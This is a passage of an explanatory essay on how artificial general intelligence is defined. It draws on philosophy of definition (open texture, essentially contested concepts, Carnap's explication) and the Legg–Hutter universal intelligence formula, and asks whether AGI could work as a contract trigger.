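# How artificial general intelligence is defined, and whether the definition can be a procedure

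## What a definition of AGI is asked to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. The term began as a name for a research aim. Companies have since written it into charters and contracts under which someone's rights, payments or duties change once AGI exists, although nobody agrees on what would count. The best-known clause of this kind was in OpenAI's agreements with its investor Microsoft from 2019 until April 2026, when the two companies dropped it.

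Suppose one company licenses its AI models to another, and the licence contains a single line about the future: "these rights end when AGI is achieved." Some years later the licensor has a model that proves new theorems and writes most of the company's software, but still bungles jobs that a new employee would manage. The licensor announces that the deal is over, and the licensee disagrees. The line would give a judge very little help in settling the dispute. The parties never specified what the system has to be able to do, how well, or compared with which people. They also left open whether the licensor itself must achieve AGI or any laboratory would count, and whether AGI must be in a product on sale or a prototype that no outsider has seen would be enough. They never agreed on a test, or on who would make the final decision. It is also unclear whether the rights would end for every model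 or only for models built after the date AGI is achieved.

A trigger is an event that changes someone's rights or duties, and it has four parts. The *criterion* is what has to be true. The *evidence* is whatever people use to find out whether it is true. The *decider* is the person or body whose ruling counts as settling the matter. The *consequence* is what then changes, and for whom. For a speed limit, the criterion is driving above 50 kilometres an hour, the evidence is a radar reading, the decider is a magistrate, and the consequence is a fine. The parts need separate names because a radar gun can give a wrong reading, and a magistrate may then convict a driver who kept to the limit. Drafters can specify any one part and leave the others open. The one-line licence states a loose consequence but gives only an undefined word as its criterion.

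Public announcements of AGI can have the same gaps. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. Even naming a test can leave the matter unsettled, because the score may depend on the software used to run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the testers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Two companies that had agreed on a threshold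 of 90 per cent, without specifying whether adapters were allowed, would still be in dispute over whether Astra had met it. There was also some doubt about which system to judge, because within days of these statements OpenAI put forward a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, and credited it to an internal model more capable than Astra.

### The name of a research aim

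The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that self-replicating molecular factories, or a military economy that ran entirely on advanced AI, would make a standoff between equal powers unstable, because neither side could risk being the second to start building. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase for the kind of AI that would have this effect. Such systems would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

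This definition suits its purpose well. Gubrud argues that people restrain an arms race because they tire, slack off and resist, and that this restraint ends when machines can do the work, whatever goes on inside them. But he was not trying to date the arrival of such machines. He expected real systems to be only roughly human-like and to develop along uneven paths that bypassed human equivalence altogether, which makes it hard to say on what day a machine matched humans.

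The term spread from a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002, about systems with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he thought the alternatives were worse. "Strong AI" implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel says the book came out in 2005, while IBM gives the date as 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title.

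Goertzel acknowledges that the name is flawed, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. Legg had co-written a paper that collected more than seventy definitions of it. These flaws matter little in a book title or the name of a movement. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the early users as an iconoclastic community that had persisted through the 1990s, when funding and interest were low and researchers who talked of building thinking machines could be dismissed as cranks. They wanted the field to be ambitious again. They also expected machines to surpass the human level, which Goertzel told Musser is "an arbitrary point". A research programme can proceed even if that point is arbitrary, but the licence in the example depends entirely on it.

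### Conditions, reports and stipulations

The obvious fix is to replace the word with a list of conditions. A condition is *necessary* for a concept if everything that falls under the concept meets it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it falls under the concept. Some concepts have a list that is both. For example, a triangle is a closed plane figure with three straight sides. Every triangle fits that description and nothing else does, so two people who disagree about whether a drawing is a triangle can settle it by counting the sides.

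The word "game" seems hard to define by a list of necessary conditions, and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made it the standard example of this difficulty. Competition is not necessary, because the card game patience has no opponent. Winning and losing are not necessary either, because a child who throws a ball against a wall does neither, and skill is not necessary because roulette requires none. People use the word every day without such a list, and philosophers still argue over whether a good enough one exists.

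A concept can have clear necessary and sufficient conditions and still be hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church. Birth in that area is both necessary and sufficient, but the area's boundary depends on how far the sound carries, which varies with the wind. A registrar who had to issue Cockney certificates would need a map and someone with the authority to draw it. Similarly, even if AGI turned out to have conditions as precise as a triangle's, they would supply only a criterion, and the licence would still need evidence and someone to decide whether the criterion had been met.

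The conditions in a definition of AGI can come from existing usage or from the writer's choice. A *reported* definition describes how people already use the term, as a dictionary does, and it can be wrong. A *stipulated* definition sets how readers are to take the term in a particular setting. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains both. It first reports that people commonly use the term for a hypothetical system that would match or exceed humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. A few paragraphs later, it stipulates that for the rest of the document AGI will mean AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that run for months. This is much more demanding than the common meaning, but it is not a mistake, because METR was choosing a meaning for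 its own document rather than describing common usage.

Hitchcock explains in *Definition* that stipulations are neither true nor false, but can be wise or unwise. Contracts contain many wise ones. Hitchcock quotes an agreement that defines "business day" as any day except Saturday, Sunday and days when banks in New York or New Jersey may or must close. No party to that agreement can object that the phrase really means something else, and anyone with a calendar and a list of bank holidays can apply it. Stipulating a meaning, however, presupposes a right to say how others shall read the word in that setting. Two companies have that right over their own contract, but not over what a regulator or the public will call AGI.

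The parties to the licence could stipulate that "AGI" means the licensee's ten-thousandth customer, and the clause would work, but it would have nothing to do with AI. They chose the word because they wanted to keep some of its ordinary meaning, so they need something between a report of how the word is used and a free choice of meaning. Philosophers call this an *explication*, a more exact replacement for an inexact concept, made for a stated purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes an explication as respecting some central uses of a term while stipulating the others, and borrows the phrase "good thing to mean" for what such a definition offers.

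A definition becomes a problem when its author makes the choices and presents the result as a finding. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that most definitions of AGI do this. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" sounds like a description, but someone had to choose which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort to allow, and those choices largely determine whether a given system qualifies. Whoever sets the definition therefore also sets when people can say that AGI has arrived. The paper also scores rival definitions. Those scores are one author's own and have yet to be independently tested, but the argument about hidden choices does not depend on them. It applies directly to the licence, where a licensor who can make these choices after signing decides when the rights end.

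### Who pays for a wrong answer

Whether a stipulation is wise depends on what people want it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a commission defining a border aims at precision, a supreme court defining "citizen" at fairness, and a chemist defining gold at accuracy, so the standards for a good definition differ. With AGI, the purposes differ in a way that simple arithmetic can capture, because there are two possible errors, a false alarm (acting as though AGI had arrived when it has not) and a missed arrival.

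Let $p$ be the probability, on the evidence to hand, that AGI has arrived. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a missed arrival. Acting now has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and waiting has an expected cost of $pM$, so acting is the cheaper course whenever

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

A regulator who thinks missing the arrival of AGI is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability that it has arrived exceeds 10 per cent. An investor with the opposite ratio should wait until it exceeds 90 per cent. If both see the same test results for the same model and conclude that the odds are even, the regulator should act and the investor should wait, and neither is making a mistake. People rarely write a probability into a rule and instead adjust the criterion for AGI, so the regulator will want one that is met early and the investor one that is met late.

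For forecasters, errors in either direction are about equally bad, but they need questions that will eventually resolve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that prediction platforms therefore have to write narrow, checkable criteria, and that narrow targets are easier to hit, which probably makes the predicted dates earlier. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while their median date for the same chance of full automation of labour was 2116. Forecasts in general have moved earlier since then, but the 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding milestones shows why a date for "AGI" should be quoted with its definition.

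Researchers can mostly do without a threshold for AGI. They want to know whether systems are improving and in what respect, so it helps to separate generality from level of skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, holds that the first large language models were already general, although barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. If that view is wrong, the consequence is more debate among researchers.

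Timing matters most to a regulator, because a mistake can lead to disaster. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it has measurable effects on society. When American factories electrified, productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades, though software may spread much faster. They argue that labour policy can wait for visible effects, but safety rules have to apply as soon as a dangerous capability exists. Such capabilities, in hacking or biology for instance, may also appear before AGI under any definition, so a safety regulator has reason to name the capability in its rule instead of AGI.

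The parties to the licence have the hardest case, because each kind of error harms one of them and benefits the other. A false alarm deprives the licensee of something it paid for, while a missed arrival makes the licensor go on sharing something it had the right to keep. No threshold therefore suits both, and once a candidate system exists, each side has a financial interest in how every vague word is read. Before then, when neither knows whom the vagueness will favour, they may still be able to agree on a rule whose workings both can foresee, or on a judge whom neither controls.

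Whether they can do so depends on three questions. Can anyone state conditions that everything deserving the name AGI meets and nothing else does? How do the existing triggers specify the criterion, the evidence, the decider and the consequence? If no one can state such conditions, can a procedure take their place, whether a test, a measurable stand-in such as computing power or profit, or the ruling of a named body?

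## Whether a concept like AGI can have necessary and sufficient conditions

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that hardly any word for a thing in the world can be completely defined. If he was right, nobody will ever find conditions that every AGI meets and nothing else does. His argument is mostly sound, but it rules out less than it seems to.

### Open texture

Waismann's "Verifiability" argued against the view that a statement is meaningful only if someone could verify it conclusively. His example was "There is a cat next door". Someone could go next door, see the animal, stroke it and hear it purr, but it might later grow to a gigantic size or come back to life after dying. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote Waismann asking whether one should then speak of a new species or of a cat with extraordinary properties. The way people have used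 the word "cat" doesn't settle the question, and neither would a closer look at the animal.

Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts say a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. No such object has to exist. Chemists of Waismann's day could identify gold by its spectral lines, and nobody was in doubt about what to call gold. But Waismann pointed out that a substance might still turn up that passed all the chemical tests and also emitted a new kind of radiation. He thought that people define gold well enough to tell it from alloys, and overlook the cases their definition has never needed to cover.

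A less fantastic example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from a dictionary of philosophy, is the word "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and she usually brought the child up as well. Medicine then made it possible for three different women to fill these roles. It is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother, because the word came into use when the question could not arise. Its users had reasonably relied on a biological fact that later stopped holding.

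Hart (1961) applied the idea to legal rules in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A motor car is certainly a vehicle, so it belongs to the *core* of the rule. Bicycles and roller skates belong to the *penumbra*, where there are reasons both for and against applying the word. An electric toy car is harder still, because the people who wrote the rule had probably never thought of one. They had decided that quiet matters more than driving through the park, but not whether quiet matters more than children's fun, so the official who deals with the toy has to make that choice. Hart says such gaps arise because lawmakers do not know what combinations of facts the future will bring, which also leaves their own aims partly unsettled.

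Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, doubted that a rule's words alone settle even its core cases. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample of a truck in perfect working order that serves as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller denied that anyone could tell whether the park rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. That question is harder to answer for a licence that ends "when AGI is achieved", because the two parties want the clause for opposite reasons, whereas the park rule has one purpose, or at least one author.

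### Other ways for a word to be unclear

The way to fix an unclear term in a contract depends on why it is unclear. An *ambiguous* term has two or more separate meanings. "Human-level", for example, can mean the level of a typical adult or that of the best specialist in each field, and the contract can specify which. A *vague* term has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. If AGI must handle "nearly all" office tasks, it is unclear whether a system that handles 93 per cent of them qualifies. The parties can settle this by setting the threshold at 95 per cent, much as people could agree, in Shapiro and Roberts's example, to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards. Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Drafters can set a threshold because they know where the unclear boundary is, but they can't write rules in advance for cases nobody has foreseen,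 such as the giant cat.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *family resemblance*, the idea behind the example of games, concerns the members that a concept already has. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (Amanpour and Ghojogh, 2026) illustrates it with three things: one has traits $a$ and $b$, another has $b$ and $c$, and the third has $c$ and $d$. They form a family because their traits overlap, although no trait is common to all three. AGI would be like this if people gave the name to a program that reasons and writes, another that writes and learns, and a third that learns and controls a robot.

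Family resemblance does not exclude necessary and sufficient conditions. The formula

$$(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) \vee (c \wedge d),$$

which reads "$a$ and $b$, or $b$ and $c$, or $c$ and $d$", fits all three members and, if the family has no others, nothing else. It is ugly but complete so far. Open texture comes in with a newcomer that has traits $d$ and $e$. The formula leaves it out, yet people who have already stretched the name along the chain may well stretch it again. The two features can also come apart, since all gold has something in common and Waismann's doubt about it arises anyway.

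Measures of intelligence are a similar patchwork. Dai and Xiao (2025) observe in *Embracing Contradiction* that IQ tests, measures of emotional understanding and measures of practical problem-solving each capture one cluster of what people mean by "intelligent". They recommend keeping all the measures of such a concept, even inconsistent ones. That is good advice for an evaluator who can publish a profile of a system, but a regulator deciding whether to license the system has to answer yes or no.

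Gallie (1956) called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested" because their users argue endlessly, and with respectable reasons, about their proper use. AGI would be contested in this way if, for example, one laboratory held that real AGI means making scientific discoveries, another held that it means doing ordinary jobs, and each campaigned against the other's view. They could keep arguing even if they agreed about everything that existing systems can do. Open texture, by contrast, causes no argument until an odd case turns up.

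### The argument in steps

Applied to AGI, Waismann's reasoning runs as follows.

1. A complete definition settles every possible case.
2. Nobody who defines a kind of thing in the world can foresee every possible case.
3. AGI is a kind of thing in the world, and the cases it has to cover are new kinds of system.
4. So no definition of AGI is complete.

In *Open Texture*, Margalit makes the general point that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can envisage them all. Waismann himself wrote that "we cannot foresee completely all the possible circumstances" in which a statement is true (quoted in Zeifert, *Rethinking Hart*).

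The argument as it stands has a gap, because a definition can settle cases that its author did not foresee. If "AGI" meant any program with more than a trillion adjustable numbers, the definition would settle whether programs that nobody has yet imagined count as AGI. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes the related criticism that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge.

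Hart writes that a lawmaker can freeze the meaning of a rule by picking out features of the plain cases and treating them as necessary and sufficient. This settles every later case in advance, but "in the dark", and some of the answers will defeat the rule's purpose. The trillion-number definition would count as AGI an enormous program that only forecasts the weather and exclude a small one that could run a company. Even this definition has some open texture, because it doesn't specify how to count a program that calls on three others.

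"Complete" therefore has to mean more than it does in step 1. A complete definition settles every case in a way that the people relying on it would accept once they saw the case. A definition that uses words in their ordinary sense will leave some unforeseen cases unsettled. Fixing the meanings of the words in advance would settle those cases, but some of them wrongly. The revised conclusion is that no definition of AGI can guarantee both that it settles every case and that the people relying on it would accept the results.

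### Objections to the premises

Most people do not need a complete definition. Jewellers trade gold every day without specifying whether a metal that emitted a new kind of radiation would still count as gold, and open texture means only that doubt is possible. Shapiro and Roberts agree that people make terms precise enough for the purpose at hand, and that there is little point in trying to decide every conceivable case in advance. Someone could accept Waismann's whole argument and still think it irrelevant to contracts.

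How much it matters depends on how often unforeseen cases arise, which, as Hart notes, varies from one field to another. Legislators can write a flat rule against killing, because few circumstances change how people judge a killing, and those few, such as self-defence, fit into short exceptions. For the "fair rate" that an industry may charge, they have to state a general standard and leave an administrative body to work out the details. AGI is closer to the fair rate. New kinds of AI system keep appearing, and even a software adapter can transform a model's test score, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. The parties to a contract also stand to gain or lose money depending on whether a doubt exists, which jewellers mostly do not. But this reply depends on how fast a particular industry changes, and for a one-year contract about a single named model, the objection may well be right.

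A bolder objection is that a profession can set necessary and sufficient conditions for a word by decree. Astronomers tried this with "planet". In August 2006, after discoveries of Pluto-like bodies had left people unsure what to call them, members of the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition in Prague. It says that a planet is a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit" (IAU, 2006). The definition passed by a large majority, without a count. Pluto, which shares its region with many other icy bodies, became a "dwarf planet". A separate motion to define "Plutonian objects" failed by 183 votes to 186.

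The decree worked within the Solar System, but it did not settle what "planet" means. *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (2025) points out that the definition leaves out planets that orbit other stars or drift free of any star, and that it does not properly explain what clearing a neighbourhood means. Alan Stern, who led the mission then on its way to Pluto, objected in *Pluto Demoted* that Earth has not cleared its zone either, that Jupiter shares its orbit with 50,000 asteroids, and that only 424 of some 10,000 professional astronomers had been allowed to vote. *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015) proposes interpreting "cleared" as gravitational dominance, calculated from the star's mass, the planet's mass and the planet's orbital period. Estimates of these three quantities are enough to classify 99 per cent of the known planets of other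 stars. Astronomers have nonetheless continued to propose new definitions.

The IAU's 2006 definition of a planet relies heavily on two footnotes. One lists the eight planets by name, and the other promises that the IAU will set up a process to assign borderline objects. Astronomers could write such a list because they already knew the large bodies near the Sun, but nobody can list the AI systems of the next ten years. AI research also has no equivalent of the IAU. In 1950 Waismann cited "A planet is a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock example of an explicit definition. He thought such definitions were useful only in simple and trivial cases, and he listed intelligence among the concepts that can't be defined this way.

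The most serious objection is that the underlying nature of a thing, rather than how people use the word for it, may settle the hard cases. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word like "water" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the stuff people call water. That nature turned out to be H₂O. On this view, speakers in 1700 were already talking about H₂O, though they knew no chemistry, and they could be wrong about whether a particular liquid was water. The same reasoning weakens Waismann's best example. Scientists now define gold by its atomic number, so whether his radiating metal is gold depends on the number of protons in its atoms. If intelligence also has a discoverable nature, then the hard cases about AGI have answers that nobody knows yet.

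Shapiro and Roberts do not take sides on whether natural kinds exist, but they doubt that all classifying words are meant to name them. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges, and neither is making a mistake. Shapiro and Roberts also ask how anyone would tell that a given word is meant to name a natural kind. AGI poses a further difficulty because the term names a breadth and level of ability, with the level set by comparison with people, whereas an atom either has 79 protons or does not. Physicists know what heat is, but their theory does not determine how warm a plate must be to count as hot. A good theory of intelligence would help greatly. It might show, for instance, that memory is essential to intelligence, or that "intelligence" covers two unrelated things, as "jade" turned out to cover two minerals. But someone would still have to choose the threshold,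 and people signing a contract about AGI this year need a definition before such a theory exists.

### Four hard cases

The word "mother" became harder to define once egg donation made it possible for one woman to be a child's genetic mother and another to give birth to it. Human abilities also usually occur together. A person who can do expert work can usually also remember the previous day's work, work alone, accept something like a normal wage, and start within days. A definition of AGI that uses the phrase "as broad as a human's" relies on these traits occurring together, but an AI system may have only some of them.

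A system could do every written task as well as an expert but keep no memory between sessions, so it could not learn over a month what a particular client dislikes. Hardly anyone would deny that people with severe amnesia have general intelligence, though few of them could hold a demanding job. Published definitions disagree about this kind of case. Aguilera Briones finds that systems which outperform an educated adult on many tasks can qualify under a definition based on performance, but not under one modelled on human psychology. A test based on the psychological definition revealed a critical weakness in storing long-term memories. If a user saved notes and fed them back at the start of each session, it would be unclear whether they counted as the system's memory or the user's, since people also keep notebooks.

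Ten thousand agents might each fail alone but succeed at any expert task when they work together, and it is unclear whether such a group counts as one system. A shipyard builds ships that no single worker could build, but people don't regard it as one worker with superhuman ability. But if the agents are copies of one program, running on one company's machines and started by one command, a customer would see a single system. It is also unclear which humans to compare the agents with. They may do better than one expert but much worse than ten thousand experts, and a definition that mentions "human-level" performance leaves open which comparison to use.

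A third system is as good as any expert but costs a thousand times as much, so a legal opinion for which a lawyer charges $2,000 costs $2 million. It has the ability, but almost nobody would use it. Whether it counts as AGI might also change while the system stays the same. If the price of running it halves every six months, it will fall to about the lawyer's fee in five years. AGI will have arrived either when the system first worked or when people could afford it, and a licence that depends on the date would have to specify which.

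The last system can do no job today but can learn any job in a week. It scores zero on present output, but it would be extraordinary under a family of definitions, described by Aguilera Briones, that measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The practical consequences depend on details that no short definition includes. A single copy would need more than nineteen years to learn a thousand occupations one after another, while a thousand copies could learn them all in a week, though each copy would then know only one.

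A drafter could add four lines to the contract to cover these cases: the system must remember earlier sessions, a group of agents counts as one system, the cost may not exceed ten times a human's, and the date is that of the first finished job. That contract would be better than the one-line licence, but each line is a choice that the word "AGI" does not dictate. The lines also cover only cases that someone has already foreseen. Once somebody has thought of the expensive expert, cost is just another vague matter that a number can fix. Shapiro and Roberts point out that new cases are easy to deal with when they arrive. People can decide them one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms, as they did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". A drafter who had not thought of the case could have done none of this. The reason to expect a fifth case is that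 the field has kept producing them, though the four examples do not prove that one will come.

### Contested or merely confused

Perhaps people would disagree about what AGI is even if they could foresee every case. Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts offers a way to check. People use such a concept to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently without absurdity, and what counts as achieving it may change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. Each party also knows that others contest its use of the word, and defends that use against theirs.

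Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height or spin. There are no points or judges, and each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they believe it plays best. Ordinary sport avoids this problem by awarding the title at regular intervals for a fixed period. The winner is the champion by definition for that period, even if it starts to play badly.

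AGI fits most of Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. Aguilera Briones judges that "intelligence", and therefore "general intelligence", is a term of appraisal, internally complex, open to revision, and used by rivals who know that it is contested. Whether "AGI" expresses praise is the least certain of these points. A laboratory that announces AGI is claiming a triumph, but Gubrud used the phrase to describe a military danger. Gallie thought praise essential because, when people are merely classifying facts, it is absurd to insist on one of several equally logical schemes unless some evidence or method favours it.

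He adds two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones. First, all the rival uses must derive from an original *exemplar* whose authority every party accepts. For example, the teams might all be trying to play like one famous team of the past. Second, it must be plausible that competition between the rivals sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved. Without these conditions, the teams may only imagine that they are playing the same game, when one is competing at fast bowling and another at straight bowling.

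Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the parties to the AGI dispute share an exemplar. The obvious candidate is the human mind, since nearly everyone explains AGI by comparison with people. But Gallie's teams revere their exemplar and try to revive its way of playing, whereas many AI researchers treat the human level as a marker to pass on the way to something else. Still, Gallie counted art as a contested concept even though he admitted that it has no single exemplar. Competition between rival benchmarks may well push researchers to build more capable systems, but a licensee gains nothing from a dispute over whether its rights have ended.

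If AGI is contested in Gallie's sense, more evidence about what systems can do will not end the dispute. Aguilera Briones takes only this prediction from the comparison. If the term is merely confused, people could end the dispute by replacing it with two or three separate terms. The parties to a contract need not know which diagnosis is right, because they have to write down which achievement they mean either way.

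### Exact definitions for a purpose

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of how to do this, which he called explication. To explicate a word, one first clarifies it informally by separating its different meanings, giving examples and counterexamples, and specifying which meaning the new concept will replace. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists Carnap's four requirements for the new concept.

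- *Similarity.* It should stay close to the old concept. A definition of AGI that excluded a system able to do everything people do would fail here.
- *Exactness.* It should leave less room for interpretation. "Does each of these 500 tasks at least as well as the median person paid to do it" is more exact than "human-level".
- *Fruitfulness.* It should figure in many general statements, such as scientific laws. A good definition of AGI would let people say what tends to follow, for wages or for security, when a system meets it.
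- *Simplicity.* It should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's requirements can conflict. The trillion-number definition is simple and fairly exact, but has little to do with what anyone means by AGI. The list of 500 tasks is closer to the ordinary meaning, but it is long and goes out of date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, fruitfulness is a matter of degree, and simplicity matters only for choosing between candidates that satisfy the other requirements. Carnap's method therefore gives people reasons to prefer one definition to another, but no formula for choosing the best one. He also held that an explication cannot be correct or incorrect in the sense of capturing the old concept exactly, because the old concept was never exact.

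Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject. A philosopher who asks what intelligence is would not learn the answer from a list of 500 tasks. The objection has less force for a contract, because the parties want a question they can settle and can agree to change the subject. Still, if the definition differs too much from what they cared about, the rights will end at the wrong time.

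W. V. Quine's version of the method guards against this. The author first states what job the old word did, then accepts any replacement that does it. Quine's example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is the ordered pair $(x, y)$ in mathematics, whose one job is to ensure that two pairs are equal only if their first members are equal and their second members are equal. Defining $(x, y)$ as the set $\{\{x\}, \{x, y\}\}$ achieves this. Defining it as $\{\{y\}, \{x, y\}\}$, a different set, also does, so it would be pointless to ask which of the two is really the ordered pair.

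Aguilera Briones calls AGI a defective concept in Carnap's sense, one that is intuitive and indispensable but, as it stands, unfit for deciding cases. Unlike the ordered pair, it serves several purposes. A labour ministry might have to start a retraining scheme once AI can replace most office staff at a similar cost, while a safety regulator might have to inspect any AI able to do an expert's work in a dangerous field. Each could define AGI exactly for its own purpose, but the two definitions would treat the four hard cases differently.

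| System | Labour ministry | Safety regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at every written task, no memory between sessions | No, because most office jobs depend on what happened last week | Yes, if one session is long enough to do harm |
| Ten thousand agents that succeed only together | Yes, if together they cost no more than the staff | Yes |
| As good as an expert at a thousand times the cost | No | Yes, because a government might pay |
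| No skills today, learns any job in a week | Not until someone has trained it | Yes, before anyone trains it |

Neither column is mistaken, and no fact about the four systems would show that either column gives the true meaning of AGI. Both definitions can be written despite Waismann's argument, but the argument implies that each will eventually have to be applied to a system its writers did not foresee. The IAU promised a process for borderline objects along with its definition of a planet for this reason.

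## The main definitions of AGI and what each says of the same system

The labour ministry and the safety regulator each needed a definition for one purpose. Researchers usually want a definition for everybody, but they disagree about what to measure. Some measure success across every possible task, while others measure performance compared with skilled adults, scores on tests of human ability, or how fast a system learns. The same model can therefore be AGI by one definition and fall far short by another, even if everyone agrees about what it can do.

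### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, later co-wrote the most exact definition of general intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) summarizes what existing definitions have in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The paper then turns that sentence into a formula.

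An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coins are the environment, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a good player would eventually notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Almost any game, exam or office job can be described this way.

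The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which mathematically is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and that never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
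- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has about a millionth.

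Without the cap of 1 on total reward, which of two agents scores higher can depend on when they are compared. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a time limit, so they admitted only environments whose rewards add up to a finite total. Each environment therefore has its own balance between early and late success.

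Legg and Hutter weight the environments unequally because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many of them, and because they wanted to reward agents for expecting simple patterns. Nearly everyone, for example, continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weighting also ranks agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one environment with a small weight and fails in the rest. A crude program that records which actions have brought the most reward, and mostly repeats the best one, scores higher because it gains a little in almost every environment.

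No computer can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires ruling out every shorter program, including those still running, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, so a longer calculation can get closer to the true score, but nobody can tell how close it is.

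The formula also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But the weights depend exponentially on program length, so a difference of only 10 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a thousand. Two testers who used different languages could therefore rank the same two agents in opposite orders. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the preference for simplicity and the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the one to prefer.

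The main difficulty with using the formula in a contract is that it ranks agents without setting a threshold for AGI, and nobody can calculate a human's score to use as one. Researchers still find the formula useful as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, defines progress in AI as a rise in a system's hypothetical Legg–Hutter score, which gives "progress" a clear meaning without anyone having to compute the score.

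### Levels of performance and generality

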